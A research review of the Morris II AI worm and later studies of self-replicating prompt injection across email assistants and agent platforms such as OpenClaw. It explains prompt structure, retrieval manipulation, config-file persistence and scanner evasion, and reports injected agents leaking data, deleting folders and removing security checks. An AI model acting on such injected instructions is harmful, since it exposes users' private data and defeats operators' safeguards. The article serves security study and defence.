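# The Morris II AI worm as evidence that attacks spread across networks of AI agents

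## How Morris II copied itself between email assistants, and what was measured

Morris II is a computer worm that security researchers Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in a laboratory to show that malicious text can spread through AI email assistants. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), they hid instructions in an ordinary-looking email. When an assistant came across that email while drafting a message, it copied the instructions into the draft, along with private details from the user's other mail, and the message could carry both into the next mailbox. They posted the paper in March 2024, reworked it around larger experiments in January 2025, and published a further revision at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, later in 2025. The versions report different experiments, so figures from one do not apply to another.

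A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next, often without any action by their users. Morris II is named after the Morris worm of 1988, the first to spread over the Internet, which also came from Cornell. Morris II relies on how language models handle text, whereas older worms typically got in through faults in operating systems and network protocols, or by tricking someone into opening an attachment.

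### Prompt injection and retrieval

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the application adds as one stretch of text. It cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions it should follow and which are only material to read. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which Nassi co-wrote, distinguishes two ways of exploiting this. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the application and types the manipulative text. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets another user by planting instructions in a web page, document or email, and the model follows them as if that user had given them. A single planted text can affect every user whose application reads it.

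Email assistants are exposed to this because they need old emails to write sensible new ones. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored documents that resemble the current request and gives them to the model along with the request. The application first converts each stored email into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. When the user wants a draft, the application converts the request in the same way and passes the emails with the closest embeddings to the model. The number of emails it passes is the context size. Morris II also requires a live store, meaning one that automatically adds every incoming email, including those from strangers.

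### The path of one infection

Suppose an attacker sends the infected email to user A. A's assistant files it in the store, and nothing else happens yet. A does not have to click a link or attachment, which is why the authors call the worm "zero-click".

Later, A wants to write to user B. A may ask the assistant to write a full email from a subject line, add detail to a few typed lines, or reply to an email from B. In each case the assistant searches the store for related mail. If the results include the infected email, the model reads it and follows its instructions. The resulting draft contains a normal message, some of A's private data and a complete copy of the instructions. Once A sends it, B's assistant stores it, so B's store now holds an infected email, as A's did. Each transfer from one assistant to the next is a hop.

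Cohen and colleagues call this kind of spread passive because an infected mailbox does nothing until an unrelated email happens to make the assistant retrieve the infected one. The spread can fail if the search misses the infected email, the model ignores or garbles the instructions, or A notices something odd in the draft before sending it. Cohen and colleagues concede that both the prompt and the stolen data are visible in the draft. They note that an attacker could make the prompt invisible with special characters, but a careful reader could still see the data.

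### What the prompt consists of

Morris II spreads through a self-replicating prompt, an injected prompt that makes the model copy it into its own output, so that the next system to read that output receives it too. The prompt begins with an override, called a jailbreaking command in the paper, meant to make the model put the email's instructions ahead of its own rules. It also includes an instruction to reproduce the prompt and an instruction for the payload, the harmful task that the prompt carries besides copying itself. In the main experiments, the payload was to collect contact details and other confidential information from the emails in the model's context. Harmless text before and after the prompt makes the email resemble normal mail.

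In the March 2024 version Cohen and colleagues expressed the central property as G(x) → x, where G is the model and x the prompt: put x in, and x comes out. The revised version has a fuller formula that follows the prompt along a chain of assistants:

G^(n−1)(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₁ ‖ suf₁) → preₙ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ pₙ ‖ sufₙ

The double bar means that one piece of text follows another. The letter j stands for the override, r for the copying instructions, and m for the payload instructions; p is the material that the payload produces, such as a list of addresses, and pre and suf are the harmless opening and ending. The exponent n−1 means the text goes through the model n−1 times, with each output serving as the next input. The parts with subscripts may change from one email to the next, because each assistant writes its own greeting and leaks its own user's data. The override and the two sets of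 instructions have no subscript because they must come out unchanged. If they do, the nth email contains the same working instructions as the first.

An ordinary prompt makes a model produce data, whereas the Morris II prompt makes it produce another prompt. The 2024 Morris II paper compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ends up running as a database command. Brodt and colleagues have since argued that the comparison understates the danger, because an SQL injection usually does its damage inside one database, while an injected prompt can use any permission the application has.

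### The March 2024 version

The first test of the worm used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. One of the researchers supplied 50 emails from an academic account, 25 received and 25 sent. For each received email, Cohen and colleagues put the remaining mail and the infected email in the store and had the assistant write a reply. They repeated this at ten context sizes between 5 and 50, for 250 queries in all.

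With Gemini Pro, a larger context made the search more likely to fetch the infected email but made the model less likely to copy the prompt and leak data. With 5 to 15 emails in the context, the model did both every time it saw the infected email, but the search fetched that email only 5–10% of the time. With 35 to 50 emails, the search fetched it 65–100% of the time, but the model then did both in at most 30% of those cases. The worm spread best with 20 to 30 emails, when by the paper's estimate it would reach a new host once in every two to five emails received. GPT-4 also copied the prompt perfectly at small context sizes. For contexts above 35 emails, the paper contains two conflicting ranges for GPT-4, 30–50% and 0–30%, so those figures are of little use.

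This version also contained a second worm, which spread actively. It targeted an assistant that uses a model to decide whether to forward an incoming email, answer it or treat it as spam, and then acts on that decision. The researchers took a genuine advertisement that the model had classed as spam and made tiny changes to the pixels of the attached image until the model classed the email as one to forward. The application then forwarded it without waiting for further correspondence. Computing such an image required full access to the model's internals, and the researchers used LLaVA, a small open model that reads both images and text. They did not measure this worm's rate of spread because they reasoned that a forwarded email propagates by design. In a separate test on ten pictures, the method became less reliable as the hidden text grew longer.

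Cohen and colleagues ran these experiments on their own laptops, with virtual machines as the victims. They wrote the application themselves and used their own emails, which they gave voluntarily. They did not test existing products, to avoid releasing a worm, and they reported their findings to OpenAI and Google through the companies' bug bounty programmes.

### The revised experiment

In September 2024, *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, by the same authors (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), included the worm in a broader argument that jailbreaking a model increases both the severity and the scale of attacks on RAG applications. The January 2025 revision of the original paper concentrated on the RAG worm, used a larger set of emails, and added the Virtual Donkey, a guardrail (a check that blocks or flags a model's suspicious inputs or outputs).

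The mail came from Enron, the American energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse. Cohen and colleagues picked 20 employees at random and gave each a mailbox of 100 emails, half received and half sent. The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash. A copy counted only if the override and both instructions reappeared character for character, which probably understates the worm's abilities, since a slightly altered prompt may still work. The standard for the payload was looser, and a draft containing even one sensitive item from the context counted as a success. The combined success rate, found by multiplying the rates for retrieval, copying and payload, is the share of drafts in which the assistant fetches the infected email, copies the prompt in full and carries out the harmful task.

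Retrieval depended heavily on how the infected email began. "Here Comes the AI Worm" compares five 63-word openings, with the rest of the email unchanged. When the assistant fetched 70% of the mailbox, an opening taken from Wikipedia's article on Enron had a retrieval rate of 77.1%, against 19.5% for a friendly greeting. The paper concludes that an attacker can aim a worm at a particular organisation by writing its name into the email. That seems partly right, but an assistant that picked 70% of the mailbox at random would retrieve the infected email 70% of the time. The Enron opening therefore did slightly better than chance, and the greeting did far worse.

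The retrieval rate also depended on the embedding method. With 60% of the mailbox fetched and the Enron opening in place, the rate was 57.1% for Google's Text-Embedding-004. For GTE, a freely available alternative, it was 34.7% with the medium model, 34.0% with the large and 19.9% with the small. The attacker cannot choose which embedding method an application uses.

In the main test, Cohen and colleagues placed the infected email, with its Enron opening, in each of the 20 mailboxes. For each employee, the assistant then wrote 50 new emails from subject lines, enriched 50 drafts and answered 50 received emails, for a total of 1,000 runs per task. At a context size of 20, the combined success rate was about 20% for replies and for enriched drafts. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the subject lines did not contain the word "Enron" and the search found the infected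 email less often.

The Morris II paper interprets the 20% as meaning that the worm would reach a new client with every fifth email a user sends or receives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the figure as roughly one generated message in five, and adds that the work shows such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread on public email systems. Twenty emails were a fifth of each mailbox, so picking emails at random and copying the worm perfectly would have produced about the same rate.

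A worm's reproduction number is the average number of new systems that each infected system infects. The infection grows when this number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. If one email in five spreads the worm, an infected user who sends ten assistant-written emails to ten different people, all with clean mailboxes and the same kind of assistant, would infect two of them on average. A user who writes only to the same two colleagues can infect at most two, however many emails they send.

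The stolen data were less reliable than the payload score suggests. A separate test of 1,000 drafts used a version of the worm that collected only email addresses, and compared its output with the addresses actually present. The F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78 with ten emails in the context and 0.58 with a hundred. Between 26% and 37% of the addresses in the output were wrong, often because the model made up an address to match a person's name in an old thread.

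### Twenty hops

A worm also has to survive repeated copying. To test this, Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the prompt along each sequence. For each employee, they picked a sent email at random and had the model write a new message from that email's subject line, with the infected email in the context. They used the output as the next employee's infected email, so any damage to the prompt at one hop could pass to the next.

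For context sizes from 10 to 100, the share of drafts with both a full, exact copy of the text and a working payload stayed above 90% until the 11th hop. From the 12th to the 20th hop, it fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on the context size. The paper attributes the decline to randomness in the model's output.

They then fixed the context size at ten and compared GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate stayed around 100% throughout with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had dropped to 64% by the 20th hop with Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four models are from 2024, and the comparison used a single prompt, so it is weak evidence about which company's models resist such attacks better.

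The hop test assumed that the infected email was retrieved at every hop. The researchers put it into the context themselves each time and let the search choose only the remaining emails. The drafting task was to write an email from a subject line, the task with the poorest retrieval in the main test. The 20% figure does include retrieval, but it comes from mailboxes that already held the infected email, and no draft from that test infected another mailbox. The researchers therefore did not measure the whole process of spread from one mailbox to another in either the March 2024 paper or its January 2025 revision.

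Multiplying the two results would not give the missing number either, because retrieval depended heavily on the email's opening, and according to the formula the opening changes at each hop. The main test used the attacker's own paragraph about Enron. In the second mailbox, the infected email would begin with whatever the first assistant had written, which might resemble the victim's other mail more or less closely than the Enron paragraph did.

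The attacker's potential gains were also limited. The RAG worm's prompt influenced the text of an email but not its recipients, which the application and its user determined, so it could not send data back to the attacker. Private details went to whomever the victim was already writing to, and the paper describes the purpose of such an attack as embarrassing people by exposing their information to others in the network. In the image-based version, the worm did trigger the sending, but the model still chose the addresses from the user's recent correspondence.

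### The conference version

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), written for the CCS conference, renames the worm RAGworm and adds promoting content and distributing propaganda to its payloads. Its new main finding is that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within the first one to three days, depending on how many emails its user sends per day. That is a reproduction number of at least 20, far above the threshold of 1 for growth.

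The abstract gives this figure without its derivation. The authors probably scaled up a success rate per email, since the figure depends on daily email volume, but they may have simulated the spread directly. At the earlier rate of one success in five, 20 new infections would take about 100 assistant-written emails, all to people whose mailboxes were not yet infected. Over one to three days, that is roughly 33 to 100 emails a day from a single user, which is heavy use by most standards. If the success rate was higher in the new experiments, fewer emails would be needed.

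The conference version also dealt more directly with real products. Cohen and colleagues list two demonstrations in its code repository. One shows how many stored documents Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini Workspace retrieve when they assist with work email, and the other shows RAGworm running from end to end on Gemini Workspace.

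## What multi-agent risk reports cite as evidence of spreading attacks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) compares attacks on networks of AI agents to computer worms but does not cite Morris II. Its evidence comes from three other experiments, all from 2024. One spread an image, another spread a false fact, and only the third spread a self-replicating text prompt.

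### The comparison with worms

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published the report. The report has 44 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies. It covers risks that arise, or get much worse, when many AI agents interact, and it discusses spreading attacks in two places.

In a passage on error propagation, Hammond and colleagues first discuss accidental errors. Information can degrade as agents pass it on, and so can instructions when one agent delegates work to another. To illustrate this, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer ten factual questions about the article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They add that some networks may also spread errors that an attacker introduces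 on purpose. However, degradation can also hinder an attacker, because a self-replicating prompt has to survive copying. In the Morris II hop test, it often failed to do so after the 11th hop.

In the second passage, on cascading security failures, Hammond and colleagues argue that a local attack on a network of agents can have very large effects, partly because it is hard to find out which agent has failed. They give computer worms as the classic example of a threat that depends on networks, and write that recent work offers "preliminary evidence" that similar attacks work on language-model agents. Both passages cite the same three papers.

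### An image spreading among simulated agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that chat in pairs about images. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text, and kept a short record of recent chats and an album of up to ten images. In each round, the program randomly split the agents into pairs of one questioner and one answerer. The questioner picked an image from its album, wrote a question about it and sent both to its partner. The answerer replied and saved the image in its own album.

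To make the infectious image, the researchers took an ordinary picture and changed either all its pixels slightly or only a thin border. They adjusted it until the questioner's search picked it whatever topic the questioner planned to discuss, and both the questioner and the answerer wrote the same chosen harmful sentence. This required access to the model's internals, as did the image version of Morris II.

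When the image started in one album among 256 agents, 88% to 94% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once by round 16, and nearly all had by round 24. In the largest run, with a million agents, nearly all had done so before round 32. Hammond and colleagues describe that run as a single image in a network of up to a million agents, but the researchers who ran it put copies of the image in 1,024 albums at the start to save computation.

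This simulation covers the whole cycle of retrieval, harmful output and transfer to the next agent, repeated over many rounds, which the March 2024 and January 2025 Morris II experiments did not. But copying was much easier in Agent Smith because the application sends the image file itself, so late copies are as good as the first. In Morris II, the model has to write the prompt out again, and an error can break it. The Agent Smith infection also spread when the researchers added random flips, resizing and compression, though the attack then needed larger changes to the image.

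Gu and colleagues also tried written instructions, once as plain text and once inside an image, but neither infected any agents. LLaVA-1.5 may have been too weak to follow the instructions. Whatever the reason, Agent Smith is poor evidence for text worms.

### When an infection grows or dies out

The paper describes the spread with an equation much like those used for infectious diseases:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

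Here c is the share of agents carrying the image, and t is time in chat rounds. β is the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects a clean partner. γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, which happens when newer images push it out of the album. The first term represents new infections, and the second represents recoveries. The first term contains a half because only half the agents ask questions in any round, and (1 − c) because a carrier can infect only a clean partner.

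If β is greater than 2γ, the infection grows until the share of agents carrying the image reaches 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise it dies out, however many agents carried the image at the start.

Early on, when almost every partner is clean, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average. It therefore infects β/(2γ) others in total. This is the reproduction number, and it is above 1 exactly when β is above 2γ. With invented values of 0.8 for β and 0.1 for γ, each early carrier infects four others on average, and the infection levels off at 75% of the agents.

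According to the equation, starting from one copy instead of 1,024 would add about 14 rounds in the ideal case, where every question infects a clean partner and no agent recovers. That is a modest delay, so starting with 1,024 copies does little to weaken the result.

An email worm's reproduction number is the number of assistant-written emails an infected user sends before someone removes the infection, multiplied by the share of emails that carry the worm successfully and the share that reach uninfected users of a vulnerable assistant. In a made-up example, suppose 20% of emails carry the worm successfully and 40% go to uninfected users of a vulnerable assistant, all of them different people. A user who sends 10 emails then causes 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 new infections, and a user who sends 20 causes 1.6.

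If each infected user infects an average of 0.8 others, 100 infected users infect 80 people, who infect 64, and the outbreak ends after about 500 infections. If the average is 1.6, the 100 infect 160, who infect 256. Growth slows as the worm runs out of new victims and stops once only 25% of emails reach someone who is both vulnerable and uninfected. The same worm can therefore spread or die out depending on how many emails people send and how many of their contacts use a similar assistant, which can't be determined by testing the prompt alone.

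A single average can mislead when agents differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example, also with invented numbers, in which some agents are well connected and others more isolated. Each infected connected agent infects an average of 0.75 other connected agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each infected isolated agent infects an average of 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 connected ones. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1, but infections passing between the two kinds make the total grow by about 9% per generation. A company that tested each kind separately would wrongly conclude that both were safe.

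### A text prompt passed between agents

Of the three experiments, the one in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is the closest to Morris II. Its prompt also contains an override, a payload and instructions to copy itself. It adds a kind of shared note where each infected agent can leave data for the next.

They tested the attack on a chain of agents inside one application, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the prompt, and later agents planned, summarised and edited the answer. For data theft, the chain included an agent that could read a file of made-up personal data and another that could write code to send the data out. If all the agents involved followed the prompt, the data went straight to the attacker. The RAG version of Morris II could not send data straight to the attacker because it had no control over who received the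 email.

The researchers compared the self-replicating prompt with an ordinary injection that did not copy itself. When every agent could see the full message history, self-replication raised the success rate of scams, malware links and false content by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5. For data theft, self-replication helped in chains of three agents, but in longer chains the self-replicating prompt did slightly worse than the ordinary injection. They suggest that copying the prompt made an already complicated task harder.

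When each agent saw only part of the history, the self-replicating prompt succeeded about 20% less often, but the ordinary injection often failed to get past the second agent. Self-replication therefore seems to matter most when agents see little of one another's messages. Separate mailboxes are an extreme case, since the second assistant sees only what the first one's user sends.

GPT-4o, the stronger model, was better at recognising and ignoring the prompt, but GPT-3.5 resisted more attacks overall, often because it garbled the prompt or failed to act on it. A worm that depends on exact copying may work better on a model that follows instructions more precisely.

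A second experiment placed 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where they met in random pairs and talked. Each agent kept memories and retrieved the three that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. GPT-4o set the importance score in a separate call. It initially gave the infectious prompt an average of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added text to the prompt to manipulate the scoring, which raised the average to 10. The prompt then reached every agent in about 5 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50.

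Morris II depends on retrieval in a similar way. Even if a model copies a prompt perfectly, the reproduction number stays below 1 if the prompt is rarely retrieved. The town result therefore supports the idea that an attacker can word a prompt so that it is retrieved more often, as Cohen and colleagues did with their Enron opening.

Both tests made the attack easier than it would be in ordinary use. In the town, the researchers began by overwriting one agent's system instructions, and the agents had no work to do for a user. In the chain, the application itself passed each agent's output to the next, so the prompt never had to move from one person's system to another's.

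The more recent *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports tests of 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system built to resemble one in production. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time before the researchers added defences. This rate does not show how many further agents each infected agent would infect, so it cannot be converted into a reproduction number.

### A false fact in a group chat

The third experiment cited in the report used an agent with altered parameters instead of a prompt worm. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the platform controls every agent's prompt, so the attacker cannot inject instructions and instead supplies one altered agent. They first trained this agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, real or made up. They then edited its parameters so that it held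 a false belief, for example that a particular baseball player plays football.

The altered agent joined four normal ones for three rounds of discussion about that fact, in a chat where everyone saw every message. The experiment used three small open models and two sets of 1,000 facts. After the discussion, the normal agents gave the false answer in 22% to 51% of cases, but only about 10% to 18% when the falsehoods were offensive or harmful. The rate also fell in larger groups. With one of the models, it was 42% in a group of five and 29% in a group of ten. Unlike a worm, which has more potential victims in a larger network, the altered agent had more normal agents to persuade in a larger group.

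In the test most relevant to Morris II, Ju and colleagues stored the conversations in a retrieval system and let normal agents consult them later, without the altered agent present. These agents gave the false answer in about 19% to 51% of cases, depending on the model, the set of facts and the number of passages retrieved. This result, which the researchers call a second hop, shows that stored text can mislead agents that retrieve it later, as an infected email does in a mailbox. However, the text contained no instruction to copy itself, and the researchers did not test whether the misled agents would mislead others.

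### Papers that cite Morris II

In one respect, Morris II would have suited the worm comparison better than any of these experiments, because it was designed to pass between different users' mailboxes, much as a computer worm passes between machines with different owners. Its first version was also available before two of the three cited papers. Hammond and colleagues do not explain why they left it out. They exclude risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and they may have counted Morris II among those. Lee and Tiwari, whom they cite, describe it as an attack on one person's lone assistant, which then passes the prompt on to other people, for instance by email. That is a fair account of the design, although the attack needs at least two assistants to spread.

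Other descriptions claim more than the experiments showed. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) calls Morris II "fully autonomous" and describes it as spreading through email agents and chains of documents "without user interaction". McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu work at Preamble, a company that holds a patent on defences against prompt injection. Nobody has to click on the infected email, but in the RAG version, the one the paper describes, a user has to ask for a draft and then send it. Only the image version forwarded itself, and it did not use retrieval. The paper also presents Morris II as building on Prompt Infection, which came out seven months after Morris II and cites it.

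*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) uses Morris II more cautiously, citing it only as evidence that such attacks are feasible. It also separates attacks that researchers built and measured under controlled conditions (Level A) from security problems observed in real, unmodified systems (Level B) and confirmed harm outside the laboratory (Level C). By these definitions, the main Morris II experiments belong in Level A. The later demonstration on Gemini Workspace might qualify for Level B because it used a real product.

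The same paper warns against combining evidence for separate steps into a claim about a whole attack, because each step may work in its own experiment but its success rate can change when the steps have to work together. This applies to the three experiments behind the worm comparison, which were rightly called "preliminary" because they used different models, ways of copying and kinds of network.

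## Whether the result holds outside a laboratory email system

The main Morris II experiments used models from 2024, mailboxes of 100 emails and an email application that the researchers had written. Nobody read the drafts before the next step. Outside the laboratory, a worm would meet different conditions, some of which would slow it down. Researchers have since tested several of these conditions separately. They have also built self-replicating prompts for agent platforms that people use, although they ran the attacks on isolated copies of those platforms.

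### Commercial products

Success rates from the researchers' own application may not apply to a commercial assistant, which may filter incoming mail or check what the model writes. The later demonstration on Gemini Workspace shows that the attack can work on a real product, but not how often.

Other attacks have shown that commercial assistants follow instructions hidden in outside content. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao et al., 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email to extract sensitive data without any action by the user. In September 2026 the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An attacker could put instructions in a sales enquiry form and make the agent reveal customer data, again without a click (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating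 Prompt Injections*, 2026). Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by 19 August.

Neither attack copied itself. They show that a stranger's text can take control of a commercial assistant, which a worm must do to each assistant it infects, but not that the assistant would then send a working copy of the text to someone else.

### Larger mailboxes

An assistant that fetched 20 emails at random from a mailbox of 10,000 would include the infected one only 0.2% of the time, against 20% in the Morris II test. To be fetched from a mailbox that large, the infected email would have to resemble the user's request much more closely than most other emails do, but even the Enron opening did little better than chance in the small mailboxes.

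Chang and colleagues tested retrieval from much larger stores, using 11 standard document collections on subjects such as news, finance and science. One collection held 8.8 million documents. They added a single malicious text and asked ordinary questions, and the system passed the five closest matches to the model. Without extra wording to help it get retrieved, the malicious text was never among them. Repeating the expected question inside the text helped only modestly. On this evidence, the objection is serious for a worm whose author makes no special effort to have it retrieved.

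The researchers then put a short string of words or word fragments in front of the malicious text. A program searched for strings that brought the text's embedding close to that of an expected question, using only the embedding provider's public interface. With as few as ten fragments, a search for the question returned the malicious text nearly every time, across all 11 collections and eight embedding models. With OpenAI's embeddings, the cost could be as low as $0.21 per question. In a test of the whole attack, a user asked only for a summary of emails on a common subject. One such malicious email made a group of agents running on GPT-4o steal the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in about 80% of trials.

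A large mailbox is therefore little protection against an attacker who can guess what the user will ask and knows which embedding model the assistant uses. Retrieval is harder to achieve with a worm, because each new victim asks different questions. The model would also have to copy the string intact, which may well be harder with unrelated fragments than with a normal sentence. The study covers single attacks, so it does not show whether a worm could maintain this retrieval rate over several hops.

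### Sending without review

In the RAG version of Morris II, users may notice the copied text before they send a draft. If half of users noticed it and deleted the draft, the reproduction number would halve. That would stop a worm with a reproduction number of 1.6, but not one with a reproduction number of 20, the figure in the conference version of the paper.

This protection disappears when an agent sends messages by itself. Many newer agents do, because their job includes answering mail and chat messages without supervision. Some platforms let owners require approval for risky actions, but approvals take time. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites one user of the agent platform OpenClaw who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before abandoning them.

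### Newer models

Models have become much harder to hijack since 2024. OpenAI measures this with GPT-Red, a model it trained by rewarding successful attacks on other models, while rewarding those models for resisting and finishing their original task. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), one family of direct injections succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks.

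A worm arrives by indirect injection, which models resist less well than direct injection. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If 2.87% of infected emails produced a working copy, an infected user would infect one new user, on average, for about every 35 emails sent to uninfected users of a similar assistant.

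That calculation may be too reassuring. The score is an average over many attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works reliably. The score also depends on how strong the tested attacks are. OpenAI tested GPT-Red and human testers on the same indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them while the humans succeeded in 13%. A model that resists a handwritten prompt like the one in Morris II may still be vulnerable to one found by automated search.

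### AgentWorm

The most detailed test of a self-replicating prompt on a working agent platform is AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, open-source software that runs a personal AI agent able to run commands, browse the web and exchange messages on more than 50 services. OpenClaw had over 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Each agent keeps text files with its rules and personality, and the software adds them to the model's instructions at the start of every session.

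The worm uses agents' configuration files where Morris II used the mailbox. An infected agent writes to another agent in a shared chat and gets it to add the worm to its own configuration file. When the second agent next starts a session, it treats the worm as part of its owner's instructions, carries out the payload, and passes the worm on in later chats. The software loads the file at the start of every session, so the worm does not depend on a search to retrieve it.

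The researchers tried spreading the worm as a link to a web page, as a recommendation to install a skill (an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace), and as text in the chat. They combined each of these three routes with three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further commands from the attacker's server. They ran 50 trials of each combination on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

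A trial counted as a success only if the second agent stored the worm, carried out the payload after a restart and then included the worm in its reply to an ordinary message. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks through skills succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% through chat text and 51% through web pages. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight messages per attempt. On the first attempt alone, the success rate averaged about 46% across the five models.

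Those trials ended when the second agent sent the worm out, so Zhang and colleagues ran another 90 in which they followed it for up to five hops. On average, it lasted 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 as chat text, which is the closest of the three to Morris II. With skills and web pages, the agents pass on a reference to a file that stays the same, much as the Agent Smith agents passed on an image. With chat text, the model has to write the worm out again, and the instructions became vaguer and less commanding from one agent to the next.

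Morris II's text survived up to 20 hops when the researchers supplied the infected email each time, so *AgentWorm* understates that result when it describes earlier self-replicating attacks as limited to a single hop. AgentWorm's advance is that it ran the whole cycle, from infection to onward transmission, on unmodified software.

The paper also estimates how fast the worm would spread. It assumes that each agent meets five others per round and multiplies that number by the worm's success rate, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per round from each infected agent, depending on the model. In a simulated population of 40,000 agents, the infection levelled off at 95–97% of the population when owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, and at 37–58% when they cleaned half. When owners cleaned half and each agent met only one other per round, the infection died out. The forecast therefore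 depends heavily on the number of contacts, which the researchers did not measure.

Several other conditions favoured the worm. The researchers infected the first agent themselves and installed the malicious skills beforehand, so the 82% does not reflect the difficulty of getting a skill onto the marketplace. All the agents ran on one computer and communicated through a simulated chat service, with no heavy traffic and no people who might notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop in real use.

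The agents also ran with OpenClaw's default settings, which seems realistic. The researchers examined 50 configuration files that users had posted on GitHub as backups or for active deployments. None enabled sandboxing, which keeps an agent's changes in a temporary copy and completely stopped the worm in tests. But people who publish their configuration files may not be typical users.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separate platform that scans skills for dangerous commands. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but the adapted ones passed. With MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, the adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

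### Files that agents reload on a schedule

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested a similar attack on three open-source agent platforms, which they have not named so that the developers have time to prepare fixes. Their worm mainly targets the files in which agents keep scheduled tasks. The agents read these files at regular intervals to check for work, so once the worm is in one, each check feeds it to the model again. If the agent then posts the worm in a shared channel, other agents can read and store it too.

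The worm infected a chain of three agents on each platform, starting from one message sent by an ordinary account. It also infected a chain of three agents across different platforms without being modified for them. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. In one test, the worm spread from an agent with few permissions to one that could run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. In another, an infected agent sent out its own instructions and files from its workspace.

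The evidence on success rates is weaker than in AgentWorm. Zha and Wang give a rate of 100% for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their results table does not state the number of trials. Both models are small, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The experiment shows that a worm can cross between platforms without human help, but gives little idea of how often one would.

Zha and Wang also tried to overcome the loss of detail that limited AgentWorm's chat text. They used an automated search to find wording that keeps its effect after another model summarises or paraphrases it. The resulting prompts kept more of their instructions to persist and spread than ordinary prompts did, though Zha and Wang do not report how much more. If such prompts work well in practice, a worm can survive without the exact copying that Cohen and colleagues required in their tests.

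Attacks can also spread through shared code. Brodt and colleagues describe AgentHopper, a demonstration attack on AI coding assistants. It used git repositories, where programmers store and exchange code, to persist and to reach more assistants.

### OpenAI's simulated agents

OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" on 25 September 2026. It had discovered these injections on 27 June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news article that quotes the post at length, explains that OpenAI had given the attacking model the extra goal of making its target repeat the injection where others could read it. The finding therefore shows that an automated search can produce such prompts when someone asks for them, but not that they arise by accident.

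In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to reply to an email. The agent followed instructions hidden in the email and included the whole message in its reply, so the instructions reached the recipient. In other cases, one agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file, and another removed a security check from a software build script. A more elaborate attack led an agent through a series of Slack messages until it reposted the injection.

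The targets in the email and file cases were internal models based on GPT-5.4-mini. The target in the Slack case was GPT-5.5, and a second copy of the model, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, had found the attack. These models are newer than those in the Morris II tests, so the basic behaviour is not limited to the 2024 models. OpenAI has since added self-replication to the attacks it uses in training.

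The published examples show that the copying step works on more models and tools. As Cross points out, though, they show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another.

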